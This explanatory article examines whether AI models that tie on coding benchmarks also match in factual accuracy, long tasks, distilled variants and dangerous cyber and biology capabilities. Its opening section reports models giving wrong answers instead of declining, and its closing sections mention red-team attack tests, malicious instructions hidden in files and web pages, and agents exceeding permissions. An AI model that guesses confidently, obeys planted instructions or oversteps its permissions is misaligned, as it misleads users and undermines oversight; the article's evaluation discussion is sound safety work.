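Artificial Analysis found that Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, 2026, scored in line with Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 as a coding agent. The three models still differed slightly in overall capability. Neon ranked third on the firm's general index, behind Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra and therefore ahead of Opus 5.5.

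### Guessing instead of declining

Models with similar coding scores can also differ in what they do when they don't know something. On a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis takes the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and counts how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. In October and November 2026, the rates were:

| Model and effort | Guessed when it could not answer correctly |
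|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, max | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% |

Carbon trails Opus by 4.4 points on FrontierCode 2.0, so the two count as close if the margin is five points. If each answered 100 of 200 questions correctly, Opus would also give 50 wrong answers and Carbon 11. A third of Opus's answers would then be wrong, compared with about a tenth of Carbon's.

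Coding tests mostly miss this difference, because an agent can run its code, see an error and try again. Someone who asks about a medicine or a point of law can't check the answer that way. A test also rewards guessing if it gives zero for both a wrong answer and no answer.

### The case for treating coding scores as evidence of general ability

Models that do well on one hard test usually do well on others. The Epoch Capabilities Index depends on this correlation holding across fields, since it uses a single number to predict a model's score on every benchmark.

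In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Epoch AI used a statistical method to find the combinations of benchmarks on which models differ most. The strongest combination reflected general ability, with good models scoring higher on nearly every benchmark. The next separated Anthropic's models from the rest, because they did better on agent tasks, and worse on vision and mathematics, than their general ability would suggest. So if an Anthropic model and a rival tie on agentic coding, the rival may well be better at mathematics.

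How much a coding tie says about another field depends on the correlation ρ between the two sets of scores, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated. With both scores in standard deviations, a model's score in the other field is

other score = ρ × coding score + remainder

The remainder is everything that coding ability doesn't predict, and its variance is 1 − ρ². When two models tie on coding, the first term cancels out of the difference between them, which leaves two independent remainders. So

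standard deviation of the gap in the other field = √(2 × (1 − ρ²))

Suppose models' scores in the other field have a standard deviation of 15 points and follow a normal distribution.

| Correlation with coding | Standard deviation of the gap | Chance that the gap is within five points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.2 points | 19% |
| 0.7 | 15.1 points | 26% |
| 0.9 | 9.2 points | 41% |
| 0.95 | 6.6 points | 55% |
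| 0.99 | 3.0 points | 91% |

Two models that tie on coding will probably differ by more than five points on other tasks, even if the correlation between coding scores and other scores is 0.9, which most researchers would call very strong. But a tie makes very large gaps much less likely. The probability of a gap of more than 20 points is about 3% at a correlation of 0.9, compared with 35% when the scores are unrelated.

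Correlations between tests also tend to be weaker among the leading models than across the whole market. For the top eight models on Vals AI's list for Terminal-Bench 2.1, the correlation between scores on that version and on version 4.0 is 0.61. It falls to 0.18 without the weakest of the eight, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, but the reason for the drop applies generally. Ability carries over between tests, which is clear when strong models are compared with weak ones. Among models within five points of each other, random error and differences in specialization account for much more of the remaining variation in scores.

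Parity on several tests is better evidence than parity on one. Suppose each test has a correlation of 0.8 with general ability, and the rest of its variation is unique to that test. One test then predicts another with a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, while the average of four tests predicts a fifth with a correlation of about 0.75. Adding more tests cannot raise this above 0.8, because some of the fifth test's variation is unique to it. Four coding tests would add less than this calculation suggests, since they measure shared skills that other work may not need. Someone who can run only four tests will learn more about general ability from one each in coding, science, writing and factual knowledge.

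For everyday work, the argument from correlation is often right. Mowshowitz finds that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and he uses Opus by default. He prefers Opus for editing and saves Fable for difficult, complex or long tasks.

Fronset's *Model Under the Microscope* (2026) found a similar pattern one tier down. It compared Opus 5.5 with cheaper Claude models on four routine text-processing jobs, and Opus was clearly ahead on only one, writing prompts for sections of a document (9.12 against Sonnet 5.5's 8.18). On extracting structured data, Opus (9.93) and Sonnet (9.88) both scored near the maximum. Fronset counts two models as level if their margins of error overlap, but an overlap doesn't show that the models are equal. The scores also leave out calls that returned no answer. Still, a buyer with only simple jobs doesn't need to know how the models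 compare on hard ones.

### Whether the gap grows with longer tasks

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that Fable 5's lead grows with the length and complexity of the task. If that is right, parity on short coding tasks is poor evidence of parity on a week of unattended work.

There is a simple reason to expect it. Suppose a task consists of n steps, all of which must succeed, and a model completes each step with probability p. Its chance of completing the task is p^n. If the frontier model succeeds on 99.5% of steps and the cheaper model on 99%, their results are:

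| Steps | Frontier model | Cheaper model | Gap in points | Ratio of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95.1% | 90.4% | 4.7 | 1.05 |
| 50 | 77.8% | 60.5% | 17.3 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 60.6% | 36.6% | 24.0 | 1.7 |
| 500 | 8.2% | 0.7% | 7.5 | 12 |

When two models' success rates differ by half a point per step, the gap in how often they complete the whole task is within a five-point margin on ten-step tasks and far outside it on 100-step tasks. At 500 steps the gap is smaller than at 100 because both models nearly always fail, but the frontier model succeeds 12 times as often.

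Real agents can detect and correct mistakes, so errors don't accumulate this mechanically. A model that is good at catching its own mistakes would have an even larger lead on long tasks, while a harness that runs tests after every change would narrow the gap for a model that often misses them.

The evidence mostly fits Anthropic's claim. In June, Mowshowitz reported in the newsletter thezvi that Mythos 5 led Opus 4.8 by about five points on ProgramBench, but by 21 points (55% to 34%) on RiemannBench, which covers research topics in mathematics. Fable 5.2's largest lead over Opus 5.5 in the table above is on freelance projects, half of which took the freelancers more than about 11 hours.

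Neither comparison isolates the effect of task length, though. RiemannBench differs from ProgramBench in subject as well as difficulty, and the freelance projects often involve images, video or three-dimensional design, so Fable's advantage there could come from better vision. AA-Briefcase also contains substantial pieces of work, but Opus is slightly ahead on its head-to-head ranking. A proper test would use tasks of one kind at several lengths, as METR does for its time horizons, and check whether one model's success rate falls faster than the other's as tasks get longer.

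A coding task can be hard even if it is short and clearly specified. Osmani warns that a migration or a performance optimization can have clear specifications and still need Opus, or even Fable. A company that tested a cheaper model only on well-specified bug fixes shouldn't assume that it will do as well on well-specified migrations.

### Models trained on a stronger model's outputs

A developer can make a cheaper model by distillation, which means training it on a stronger model's answers. The cheaper model could then match the stronger one on the kinds of task in the training data but fall behind on everything else, which is when coding parity is most misleading about overall capability.

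Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Human raters judged the results competitive with ChatGPT, but the models had learned its confident style without gaining its knowledge. In automatic tests of specific abilities, they closed little or none of the gap between the original open model and ChatGPT on tasks that the training data didn't cover well.

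Distillation has improved since then. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its reasoning model R1. These are the scores of R1 and the student with 7 billion parameters:

| Test | R1 | 7-billion student | Gap in points | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 | 1.03 |
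| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 55.5% | 24.3 | 1.15 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 71.5% | 49.1% | 22.4 | 0.96 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 65.9% | 37.6% | 28.3 | 1.17 |

Measured in log-odds, the student trails its teacher by almost the same amount on all four tests. In percentage points, it is close on MATH-500 but more than 20 points behind on the other three, which looks like imitation that works on only one kind of task. The MATH-500 gap is small in percentage points because both models score near the ceiling.

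This result is more favorable than the one from 2023 because the student learned to reason and didn't just copy a style. But the training examples covered mathematics, science and code, so these four tests don't measure how well the student does on work unlike its training data. A better experiment would compare the student with a second model that matches it on coding but was trained without the teacher's answers. If the student did worse on unfamiliar tasks, distillation would be the likely cause.

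The gap between public and private tests is weaker evidence. Distillation could help explain why open-weight models do relatively worse on private benchmarks, but so could memorizing tasks or tuning to public benchmarks, and developers rarely disclose enough about their training data to tell these apart. Whatever the cause, a buyer who suspects such a gap should test the cheaper model on private tasks unlike any in public benchmarks.

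### Dangerous abilities

Hacking depends heavily on programming skill, so a coding tie should predict similar ability in cybersecurity better than in most other fields. The comparisons below use the coding scores above and Anthropic's own safety tests. Anthropic ran those tests on Mythos, which has the same weights as Fable.

| Models compared | Coding | Dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 | Fable ahead by 4.0 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Mythos 5.1 substantially ahead on almost all cyber tests |
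| Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 | Opus ahead by 6.9 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Opus equal or ahead on all cyber tests, and equal or slightly ahead on AI research; only modest differences in biology |
| Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 | Sonnet ahead by 7.9 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Comparable cyber ability |
| Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Fable ahead by 3.6 on FrontierCode 2.0 | Mythos 5.2 saved experts more time in a biology exercise |

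In the second and third comparisons, the cheaper model had caught up with the frontier model in hacking as well as coding. Anthropic responded by making Sonnet 5.5 the first Sonnet model to have the kind of cyber safeguards and fallbacks it had developed for its most capable models. Coding parity is therefore a good reason to test a cheaper model for the same dangers as the frontier model.

The first comparison shows why parity in coding can't replace those tests. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 were four points apart on Terminal-Bench 4.0, within the combined margin of about five, and 0.4 points apart on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Yet Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 substantially better at tasks such as exploiting flaws in software.

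Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are less than four points apart on FrontierCode, but the gap was much wider in an exercise in biology, a field further from coding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the exercise, in which teams of experts worked on biological problems with a model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days for Mythos 5.2, nearly twice the 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. The estimates are rough, and no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the estimates measure time saved on research and analysis more than the ability to produce a weapon.

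Coding parity is even weaker evidence of how a model behaves. In tests without production safeguards, Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model it evaluated, although Opus 5.5 also had the company's best results so far on its automated audit of behavior. No one could have predicted either finding from a coding score. A developer who replaces one model with another of equal coding ability has to retest refusals, resistance to malicious instructions hidden in files and web pages, and whether the agent stays within its permissions.

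Safety testers also need to account for Fable's safeguards, which can hide what the underlying model can do, and to test the fallback model as well. paddo reports that in Anthropic's attack tests on Fable 5.1, every successful attack happened while the fallback model was running.
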